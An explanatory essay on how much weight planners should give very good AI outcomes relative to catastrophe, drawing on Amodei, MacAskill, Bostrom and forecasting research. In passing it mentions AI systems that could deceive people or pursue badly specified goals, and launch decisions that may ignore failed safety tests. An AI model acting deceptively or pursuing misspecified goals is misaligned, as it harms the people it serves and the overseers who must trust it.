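# How much weight planners should give to very good outcomes from AI, and how far forecasts can be trusted

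## What the right tail is and what it means to give it weight

Predictions of AI's effects on human life range from the cure of most diseases to human extinction. Governments, companies and foundations have to decide now how much weight to give each end in their plans. Most planning that considers extreme outcomes has concentrated on the bad end. Whether the good end deserves the same weight depends on what people value and how far they can trust forecasts.

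Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a very good outcome in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) had already set out his reasons. It imagines AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates, running in millions of copies. Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing. He guesses that such systems could make these discoveries at ten times the present rate and fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to ten. He doubts that they could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time no matter how clever the experimenter is.

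At the other end, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably lead to human extinction. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's main expectation, which is that the economy grows by 5% a year until everybody dies within seconds.

In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr plot US output per person since 1870 and possible futures with AI on one chart. In one future, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. Another ends in extinction. In a scenario between these extremes, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for a decade, which would leave output per person in 2050 only a few thousand dollars higher.

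A planner can turn such a chart into a probability distribution by ordering the outcomes from worst to best and giving each a probability, so that the total is 100%. The right tail is the very good end of the range, where outcomes are usually improbable and very valuable. The left tail is the very bad end, which includes human extinction. *Dark Speculation* (2025) objects that nobody can list all the relevant events for the most advanced AI, let alone assign them probabilities. A planner can partly avoid this problem by using broad categories, such as "extinction" or "much better than today", that together cover every possible outcome. But each category then combines very different futures, and its probability depends on a guess about cases that nobody has thought of.

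Outcomes at the far ends of the range mostly require transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that readers usually take it to mean something much smaller. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

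A funder that acts on such a number is a planner because it commits money years before it knows which outcome will occur. Governments do the same with laws and budgets. Central banks also plan. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025) set out two hypothetical scenarios for businesses and regulators to think through. AI laboratories are planners too, since they choose what to build and how fast. These planners control different things, so a laboratory can delay a dangerous model, while a central bank can do little to speed up a cure for cancer.

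### Four meanings of equal weight

Wynne and Derr see little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either extreme. By weight they mean probability. Someone who asks planners to give the right tail equal weight could mean that, or could be making one of several other demands:

- Equal probability: the very good outcome is as likely as the very bad one.
- Equal decision weight: the two count equally in a choice. A decision weight is the number by which a planner multiplies an outcome's value before adding up. Plain expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, uses the probability itself, but some formal decision rules let the two differ.
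- Equal planning effort: as much money and staff time goes into reaching the good outcome as into preventing the bad one.
- Equal public attention: journalists, politicians and companies talk about both as much.

A person can accept any one of these and reject the rest. Suppose a foundation director has $10 million to spend and sorts the next 25 years into three possible outcomes: a catastrophe, an ordinary future, and a very good outcome. She values the ordinary future at zero and, for simplicity, assumes the catastrophe is exactly as bad as the very good outcome is good.

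| Outcome | Value | Probability | Her decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | +100 | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary | 0 | 85% | 80% |
| Catastrophe | −100 | 5% | 10% |

Suppose a planner thinks the very good outcome is twice as likely as the catastrophe, and the expected value of the future is 10 − 5, or +5. She is cautious, so she counts every point of catastrophe risk double. The two outcomes then get equal weight in her decision, and her total falls to 10 − 10, or zero.

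Her spending also depends on how much each million dollars would change the probabilities. She estimates that $1 million of safety research would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. The same sum for medical AI would raise the probability of the very good outcome by only 0.05 points, since drug companies already pay for most of that work. Because she counts catastrophe double, safety research gains 0.4 units per million and medical AI gains 0.05, so all $10 million goes to safety. Without the doubling, safety research would still gain four times as much. She may nonetheless want newspapers to cover the two outcomes equally, because voters who have heard only about extinction cannot judge what they would lose from a ban on AI.

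The result in this example depends heavily on the matching values of +100 and −100. Someone who thinks extinction forfeits every future generation would assign it a far larger negative number, and catastrophe would then dominate the sum even with equal decision weights.

Amodei's own position has a similar structure. In 2024 he thought that most people underestimated both how good and how bad AI could be, but he and Anthropic had talked mostly about the risks, and he expected that to continue. One of his reasons was that market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while human action could greatly change the likelihood of the disasters. Another was that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise AI. Neither reason depends on the good outcome being small or improbable. The first does depend on the benefits arriving without help, which is less plausible for a disease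 whose sufferers cannot pay for treatment.

### Existential catastrophe and eucatastrophe

The tails are ranges of outcomes, and philosophers have separate terms for the events that move the world toward one tail or the other. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines these terms symmetrically for good and bad events. It starts with a problem in defining an existential catastrophe as extinction. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the earth, prevents all rebellion by mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and kills everyone. The regime does most of the damage in this case, even though the volcano causes the extinction.

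Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, defined it more widely to include the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential. His definition covers the regime that nobody can escape, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that it runs into difficulty if humanity has a slight chance of getting out. The takeover still seems to be an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as they would if escape were impossible. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, so it would be very odd to call the takeover one.

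They therefore define both kinds of event by expected value. An existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. An existential eucatastrophe is an event after which there is much more expected value than before, and they call the chance of such an event existential hope. Tolkien coined the word "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

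In the regime case, suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 0, and the chance of escape is 1%, the figure Greaves (2023) uses in her own version of the case in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. The takeover cuts expected value from about 100 to 1. Escape restores it to 100 and is a eucatastrophe. If escape instead becomes impossible, expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that as a second existential catastrophe, even though only one unit is lost, because their definition depends on the fraction of expected value lost.

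A right-tail outcome need not involve a eucatastrophe. On Greaves's definition, a eucatastrophe has to add at least about as much expected value as humanity's whole future already had. Curing most diseases within a decade would be extraordinarily good for people now alive, but it would not necessarily add that much. The origin of life is the standard past example of a eucatastrophe. Greaves also lists the industrial revolution as a candidate, and "friendly" advanced AI as one possible future example.

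Greaves leaves open how useful the concept is in practice. She writes that this depends on whether any such event is at all plausible, and on how much people can do, and at what cost, to make one more likely. She also finds one of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's examples obscure. They suggested that people who prepare the world for whatever obstacles come are seeking existential hope. Greaves replies that if the obstacles are further dangers, those people are simply reducing existential risk.

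Greaves also explains when seeking hope and reducing risk are the same activity. Suppose the future is worth 100 if developers learn to keep advanced AI under control and 10 if they fail, with even odds. The expected value is 55. Success would add 45 and failure would remove 45, so making success more likely both reduces existential risk and raises existential hope. If the odds of success are instead 98%, the expected value is 98.2. Failure would still destroy most of that value, but success would add only 1.8. An optimist about control therefore has a catastrophe to prevent but almost no eucatastrophe to seek, and a deep pessimist is in the opposite position. Greaves adds a complication about what counts as an event, since founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is one, but never founding any is hard to describe as something that happens.

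### Capability forecasts and welfare forecasts

A capability forecast covers what AI systems will be able to do and when, while a welfare forecast covers how good or bad the consequences will be for people. The two can differ greatly, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, where the economy looks normal until the day everyone dies. Some economists expect a much milder gap between technology and its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes "economic skeptics" who may expect human-level AI soon but put economic transformation in the 2040s or later.

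Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, designed a survey to separate the two kinds of forecast. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and told respondents that the descriptions covered capabilities, not adoption. Respondents gave each pace a probability, then forecast the US economy both with and without assuming a particular pace. The economists gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

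The economists' forecasts widened when they assumed rapid AI progress. Their pooled 10th-to-90th percentile range for annual growth around 2030 went from 0.7–4.6% to 1.2–6.4%, and the range for the share of adults working or looking for work went from 57–65% to 53–64%. The top of the growth range rose, while the bottom of the participation range fell. Scenarios from Anthropic's economists follow the same pattern, with the strongest growth accompanying the greatest disruption for white-collar workers, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

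Growth and participation are rough stand-ins for welfare, since a person who stops working may be destitute or comfortably retired. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the answers, so their ranges are a poor guide to the extremes. Still, they found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from disagreement about the pace of AI. A planner who moves her expected date for transformative AI from 2045 to 2030 has reason to shift probability away from the middle of the range for the 2030s, but she has learned very little about which tail to shift it to.

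### How to score a forecast

Forecasters who give probabilities can check them against events. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between her probabilities and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Say she gives a 70% chance that a parliament will pass a law by December. If the law passes by then, she scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it doesn't, she scores (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

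A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know rather little. If she makes ten such forecasts at 70% and seven of the laws pass, her calibration is perfect and her average score is 0.21. A colleague who gave 90% to those seven laws and 10% to the other three would score 0.01, despite being slightly underconfident.

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, which identified the best of them. Karger and colleagues apply the label to anyone who finished a year in the top 2% of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, and to highly accurate forecasters on the public site Good Judgment Open. Superforecasters stayed more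 accurate than other forecasters over several years of geopolitical questions. Vivalt notes in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) that AI has since overtaken humans at forecasting geopolitical events.

A good record on such questions may not carry over to the tails. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction is so unlike anything in the past that no set of earlier cases can supply the odds. The Brier score does not help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance this decade, another gives it 10%, and it does not happen. They score 0.0001 and 0.01, a difference too small to notice in an average over ordinary questions, although the second forecast makes the expected loss ten times as large. If the catastrophe is extinction and it does happen, nobody will be left to compare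 the scores. Amodei's forecast for medicine is easier to check, since by 2036 people can see which major diseases still have no cure.

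## The case for weighing very good outcomes as heavily as catastrophes

People who want planners to take very good outcomes as seriously as catastrophes usually argue that a very good future would be far better than an ordinary one, that decisions in the next few years affect whether it happens, and that planners neglect it. The argument needs all three premises. If the benefits will arrive whatever anyone does, a planner has no reason to spend money on them, however large they are. If thousands of people are already working to bring them about, her money would probably do more good elsewhere.

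Together, the premises support putting as much planning effort into achieving the very good outcome as into preventing a catastrophe, even if the good outcome is much less likely, as long as effort can raise its chance.

### Better Futures

"Better Futures", an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, applies the argument to the whole long-run future. Its main author is William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) writes the expected value of the future as S × F. S is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe, such as extinction, that destroys nearly all future value. F is the average value of the future if humanity does get through, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

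MacAskill puts S, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, above 80%, and F, the value of a surviving future as a share of the best feasible one, below 10%. At exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise S to 100% and the expected value to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise F to 100% and the expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

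The ratio is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), and it is very sensitive to the values of S and F. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a range from 1.9 to 9,801 and settles on roughly 100. The last row below applies the formula to someone nearly certain of catastrophe.

| Chance of survival (S) | Value if humanity survives (F) | Gain from a perfect future, compared with gain from certain survival |
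|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 times |

The ratio is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. So a reader can reject MacAskill's conclusion about scale either by being very pessimistic about survival (a low S) or by thinking a surviving humanity would do rather well (a high F).

The figure of 36 also compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. Adding one percentage point to F does 8 times as much good as adding one to S. Neither comparison accounts for the money or effort needed to gain a point.

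### Where the 10% comes from

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) measure the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, meaning one better than 99.99% of the ways things could go, a value of 1. A future is worth 0.1 if it is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

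That makes a low F a surprising claim. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives and are free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended and nature has recovered. Most people would probably refuse to risk that world on a gamble that usually ends in extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill nonetheless think that world could fall far short of the best future.

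One of their reasons is that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible. They also argue that a rich and contented society might never notice its moral mistakes. It could own digital minds as property and treat them much worse than it should, or give them votes and lose whatever is distinctive about human values. Many people in the past did not recognise the evils of their own societies, including slavery.

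A simple model shows how such mistakes could compound. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each is a random number between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. Even a future better than 99.9% of others reaches only about 0.48. A single factor near zero makes the whole product small, much as severe depression can ruin an otherwise fortunate life.

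The model shows that F could be very low, but gives little reason to choose 10% in particular. If the factors were added instead of multiplied, the average future would score 50%. The forum critique *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* points out that if hundreds of factors were multiplied, the average would be so close to zero that work on survival would hardly matter.

The same critique objects that factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than extinction. Humanity might spread suffering wildlife across the universe, or create digital minds and mistreat them, so giving humanity more power could make things worse. Moorhouse replied in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that the series left such futures out to keep its argument focused, and that he does not think they are unlikely or unimportant. Forethought's model assumes that F is positive.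 Allowing for terrible futures would lower the value of survival and give planners more reason to improve the quality of the future, but much of that work would be preventing terrible futures, which belongs to the left tail.

### Long shots

The calculation is most open to objection when it relies on tiny chances of enormous goods. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Philosophers call this kind of conclusion fanatical. MacAskill and Guive Assadi admit in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that they intuitively reject such a trade even when the chance is 0.1%.

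A planner can avoid fanaticism by putting an upper limit on how good a future can be. But if the limit is low, the common-sense utopia is close to it, so F is high. With F and S both at 80%, the ratio falls from 36 to 1.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that few limits have this effect. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's share is so small that value is again almost proportional to resources. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on how goods and bads combine. If they are capped separately, a very small proportion of bad things can spoil a nearly perfect future. They find that a great future is easy to reach on only a narrow class of views, and they think those views have serious problems.

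In the discussion thread, Moorhouse also distinguishes the plan with the highest expected value from the plan people ought to follow. He hopes that aiming for a great future and making modest improvements to the likely one will mostly involve the same actions, such as preventing anyone from gaining too much power. This is a sensible defence of the practical advice but a weaker defence of the number 36, because someone who refuses long-shot gambles has little reason to accept a scale of value built from them.

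### Whether planners can change the quality of the future

MacAskill and Assadi argue that some arrangements may become permanent this century, especially once AI can enforce them. To show that reducing the risk of extinction can make the future worse, they imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would be permanently somewhat authoritarian, making all later civilisation 5% less valuable. The expected value of the future is 99% of its potential without the government and 95% with it. A planner who considered only existential risk would choose the government and lose 4 percentage points of that potential.

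A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum version of the paper, suspects that such moderate losses are unusual and that most permanent arrangements that predictably make the future worse would eliminate more than 90% of its value. Losses that large would already count as existential catastrophes, so someone trying to prevent existential catastrophe would oppose those arrangements anyway. The world government is a counterexample only if a permanent loss of 5% is a realistic possibility, and nobody has experience of arrangements that last millions of years.

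Forethought estimates that work on the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival. Most people do not want to die, so there is a large hidden demand for safety, but hardly anyone would pay to have distant galaxies put to good use. At the $10 million that the US government uses as the value of a statistical life, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut 0.1 percentage points from the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all.

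But that indifference also makes the work harder. Forethought guesses that it is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, and MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his position. A single company can fund alignment research, whereas rules for space or digital minds need governments to agree. The work may also come too late if superintelligence arrives within about three years, or be wasted if superintelligent advisers can later do it better. The forum critique gives the example of a space treaty that people sign now and later regret, because AI could have helped them write a better one.

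In reply, Forethought points to AI safety, which looked almost hopeless a decade ago and had very few places to work or donate, but now has dozens of organisations. This example is a fair answer to the claim that early work on a vague problem is always useless. However, it is a single case, and the growth in organisations does not show how much they have reduced the risk.

Forethought estimates that the difference in scale makes work on quality about 100 times as valuable as work on survival, and it treats neglect and difficulty as roughly cancelling. That would leave work on quality about 100 times as valuable overall, but MacAskill claims only that the two are "in the same ballpark" because he is very unsure about tractability. His caution seems right, since combining the ends of Forethought's own ranges gives anything from about 0.2 times to nearly 100,000 times. A funder could use that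 range to justify some spending to find out more, but not to decide how to split a budget.

### What delay costs people now alive

A planner who doesn't care about distant galaxies may still give the good outcome great weight, because about 170,000 people die every day and advanced AI might cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of existing people count. He compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

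In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching superintelligence immediately raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the probability of failure. That holds for any x below about 97%.

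The result depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, and those years were no better than today's, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait. Each year of delay gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but about 2.5% of people die in the meantime. He derives the best waiting time as

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should not wait at all.

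If the risk today is 50% and safety work reduces it by 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years and a launch at a risk of about 19%. With a starting risk of 20% the best wait is about eight months, and with 5% it is zero. An early launch is also better when safety progress is very slow. If research reduces a 50% risk by only 1% a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves.

In more detailed versions of his model, Bostrom discounts later years, assumes that life after superintelligence is better, and gives extra years less value for people who already have many. Long waits are still rarely optimal. He also distinguishes delay before the technology exists from a deliberate pause afterwards. Safety researchers would probably learn fastest once they could test the real system, so a pause of a few months or years would be most useful then. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow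 to berth". Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, so a planner who gives extra weight to the worst off should hurry more.

The model may be right about average life expectancy and still be a poor guide to policy. Bostrom notes that the risk can also be read as the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, the simplest model would favour a launch that was certain to kill 96% of humanity, provided the other 4% lived for 1,400 years each. Almost nobody would accept that trade on behalf of others. Adding the risk aversion that Bostrom takes from health economics changes little, since it lowers the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model only from 97% to about 93%.

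The model also leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom's earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) counted them, and on that basis even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI under present circumstances "abhorrent". He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he disagrees with Bostrom about what is in an older person's interests. Another critic, in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects people to quote the surgery comparison as a general case for speed and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the narrow view as his overall position. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth knowing what each part implies.

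That is a reasonable use of the paper. Few people give no weight to their own survival or their parents', so any calculation should include the deaths that delay causes. But AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to hurry, so it is hard to say that planners neglect speed. Bostrom's model is therefore better support for keeping pauses short and well timed than for spending more on acceleration.

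### The benefits in detail, and the people who promise them

Both arguments leave the good outcome rather abstract. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes it concretely, covering biology, neuroscience, economic development, governance and the meaning of human life. Amodei expects AI to prevent or cure nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He thinks it could also cure most mental illness. His dream scenario for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year, which he thinks would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's 2024 income per person within a decade or so.

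He is less sure that AI will reduce poverty than that it will produce new treatments, because corruption and weak institutions can stop the benefits from reaching people. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it can also improve propaganda and surveillance. He wants a coalition of democracies to secure a lead in AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. The case for planning is therefore stronger for governance and for getting treatments to poor countries than for inventing them.

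An obvious objection is that Amodei's company sells AI. In *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, the legal-technology group EDRM rejects the view that the essay is only a sales pitch. Amodei has also written a sequel about what could go wrong, which he intended to jar readers who underestimate the danger, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The sequel does not make his forecasts independent, since warnings about a very powerful product also advertise its power. His claims about medicine need checking by people who know how long clinical trials take and have no shares in an AI company.

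The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes much further in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He imagines an endlessly patient tutor for every child and a brilliant assistant for every scientist, doctor and political leader. He calls fear of AI a moral panic like those that many earlier technologies provoked. In his account, sincere reformers stir up the panic, and companies that want regulation to shut out competitors exploit it. He also argues that AI is a machine with no desires, and that those who predict extinction cannot say what evidence would prove them wrong.

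The history of moral panics gives some reason to be suspicious of new alarms, but it leaves out warnings that were correct, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. A machine without desires can still do great harm if it pursues a goal that people specified badly. Andreessen's demand for testable predictions is fairer, though it applies equally to predictions that AI will save the world.

Andreessen says AI safety researchers are paid to worry, but his firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest too. If readers discount everyone with an interest, they have to judge the arguments on their merits, and the moral-panic argument is only about very bad outcomes. If Andreessen is right that extinction is very unlikely, a planner should worry less about it, but she has learned nothing about how large the benefits will be or whether achieving them depends on her help.

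### Hope as a reason to cooperate

Amodei gives a reason for describing good outcomes that does not depend on how likely they are. He writes that people need "something we're fighting for", an outcome in which everyone is better off, to put aside their quarrels. He thinks fear also motivates people but is not enough. If he is right, a planner who cares only about preventing catastrophe should still spend some time on very good outcomes, because rival governments may accept limits on AI more readily when they can see what they stand to gain.

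Amodei asserts this without testing it. The opposite is also plausible, because a detailed picture of utopia gives people more to disagree about. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* observes that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values should govern it. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, a response to a later essay by MacAskill, adds that no theorist can work out the best future in advance. Following John Stuart Mill, it argues that people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results.

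MacAskill largely agrees that nobody should commit to a particular utopia now, since people have almost no idea what the best futures would be like. He proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can find its own way to a very good future. In a viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful reflection. This goal would be easier to agree on than a particular utopia, although a government that is sure of its own values may not want to keep the alternatives open. Cures for common diseases are a more promising basis for cooperation, because governments that disagree about almost everything else still want their citizens to survive cancer.

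## The case for putting catastrophe first

A planner can believe that AI will bring cures and still put preventing catastrophe first. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the future to be wonderful for nearly everyone if humanity avoids wiping itself out. Amodei calls the risks the only obstacle to a fundamentally positive future. They give priority to preventing catastrophe because planners can change the risk and nobody could reverse the outcome. Their reasons are largely independent, so a reader can reject one and still accept the others.

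### Mistakes that nobody can correct

A government that holds back a good technology for ten years can still approve it later, but if it permits a technology that kills everyone, nobody is left to reverse the decision. So even a planner with no special dislike of risk has a reason to wait, as long as she will learn something in the meantime.

Economists call the value of that learning quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea in 1974 for wilderness that could not be restored once built on, and Henry published a similar analysis the same year. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for it: the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and delay brings new information.

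Suppose a government can launch a powerful AI system now or decide again in ten years. The system has an 80% chance of being safe. A safe system brings 10 units of benefit per decade for the next two decades, so an immediate launch brings 20 and a later one brings 10. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe that does 60 units of harm. Launching now has an expected value of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60, or +4. Never launching is worth 0, so launching now passes a simple cost-benefit test.

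But if ten years of testing will show whether the system is safe, the government can wait and launch it only if it passes. That plan is worth 0.8 × 10, or +8, which is twice the value of launching now, even though the government loses a decade of benefits.

| Situation | Launch now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe is permanent and testing gives a clear answer | +4 | +8 |
| The catastrophe is permanent and testing shows nothing | +4 | 0 |
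| Engineers can repair the damage, for a total loss of 5, and testing gives a clear answer | +15 | +8 |

Waiting is best only when the damage is permanent and the tests are informative enough. A test that passes every safe system has to catch more than two-thirds of the unsafe ones before waiting is better than launching at once. If it catches only half, waiting is worth +2.

Bostrom includes imperfect tests in one of his 2026 models of when to launch superintelligence. A system with a 20% risk of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so the tests identify terrible systems but rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improve the expected result, though he adds that this improvement depends on whether the people in charge will delay a launch after a failed test.

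Slowing down also helps only if there are models worth studying. Amodei thinks it made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

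Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects researchers to learn much more slowly. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. But if learning is slow, each reduction in risk requires a longer delay, so waiting many years is worthwhile only if the possible loss is enormous.

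### "Astronomical Waste"

The best-known argument that the loss is enormous starts with a case for settling space quickly. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has roughly 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. That is enough for about 10³⁸ simulated lives each century. Even if only biological humans count, at 10 billion per star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

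Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though the reason for speed seems overwhelming. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the resources last a billion years, 1% of their value equals ten million years of use. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

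So for this utilitarian, reducing existential risk is "priority number one, two, three and four". Bostrom's title used "astronomical waste" to mean the cost of delay, but later authors mostly use it to mean the loss from extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*.

The argument requires that extra happy lives add value no matter how many already exist, and that distant lives count about as much as present ones. Bostrom thinks both assumptions can be loosened somewhat. The conclusion changes for someone who cares only about existing people. If none of them will live to see the stars settled, extinction would shorten each life by an average of 40 years, a loss Bostrom considers similar in scale to world poverty and disease. If some of them might live that long, speed matters too, because they have to survive until the benefits arrive. His 2026 paper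 on timing develops this second case.

The calculation shows that safety matters more than speed, but there are other ways to pursue a very good future than reaching it sooner. MacAskill wants to make the future better, and a 1% improvement in a billion-year future is also worth ten million years of delay. The 2003 argument gives no reason to prioritize survival over improving the future.

Bostrom later proposed a rule that does prefer survival, which he calls maxipok. Under this rule, quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule gives no credit for turning an acceptable future into a superb one, and MacAskill and Assadi's example of the authoritarian world government shows how it can go wrong. Bostrom offers it only as a rule of thumb, and it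 works well enough if planners can change the chance of survival but have little idea how to improve what follows.

### How the value of the future changes the badness of extinction

Most people do not think about extinction in Bostrom's way unless prompted. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone who answered ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference between no deaths and 80% dying was greater than the difference between 80% and everyone dying. People who think the difference between 80% and everyone dying is greater consider extinction uniquely bad.

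The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. One included a reminder that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction. Another described that future as very long and better than today in every way, without war, crime or depression. Two more made the immediate harm less vivid. In one, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and in the other, the victims were zebras instead of people. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

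| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survival leads to a utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the US sample 855 and the student sample 196. All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the US result for sterilisation. Schubert and colleagues also put the question to 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. Even without further information, 86% of those in this group who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

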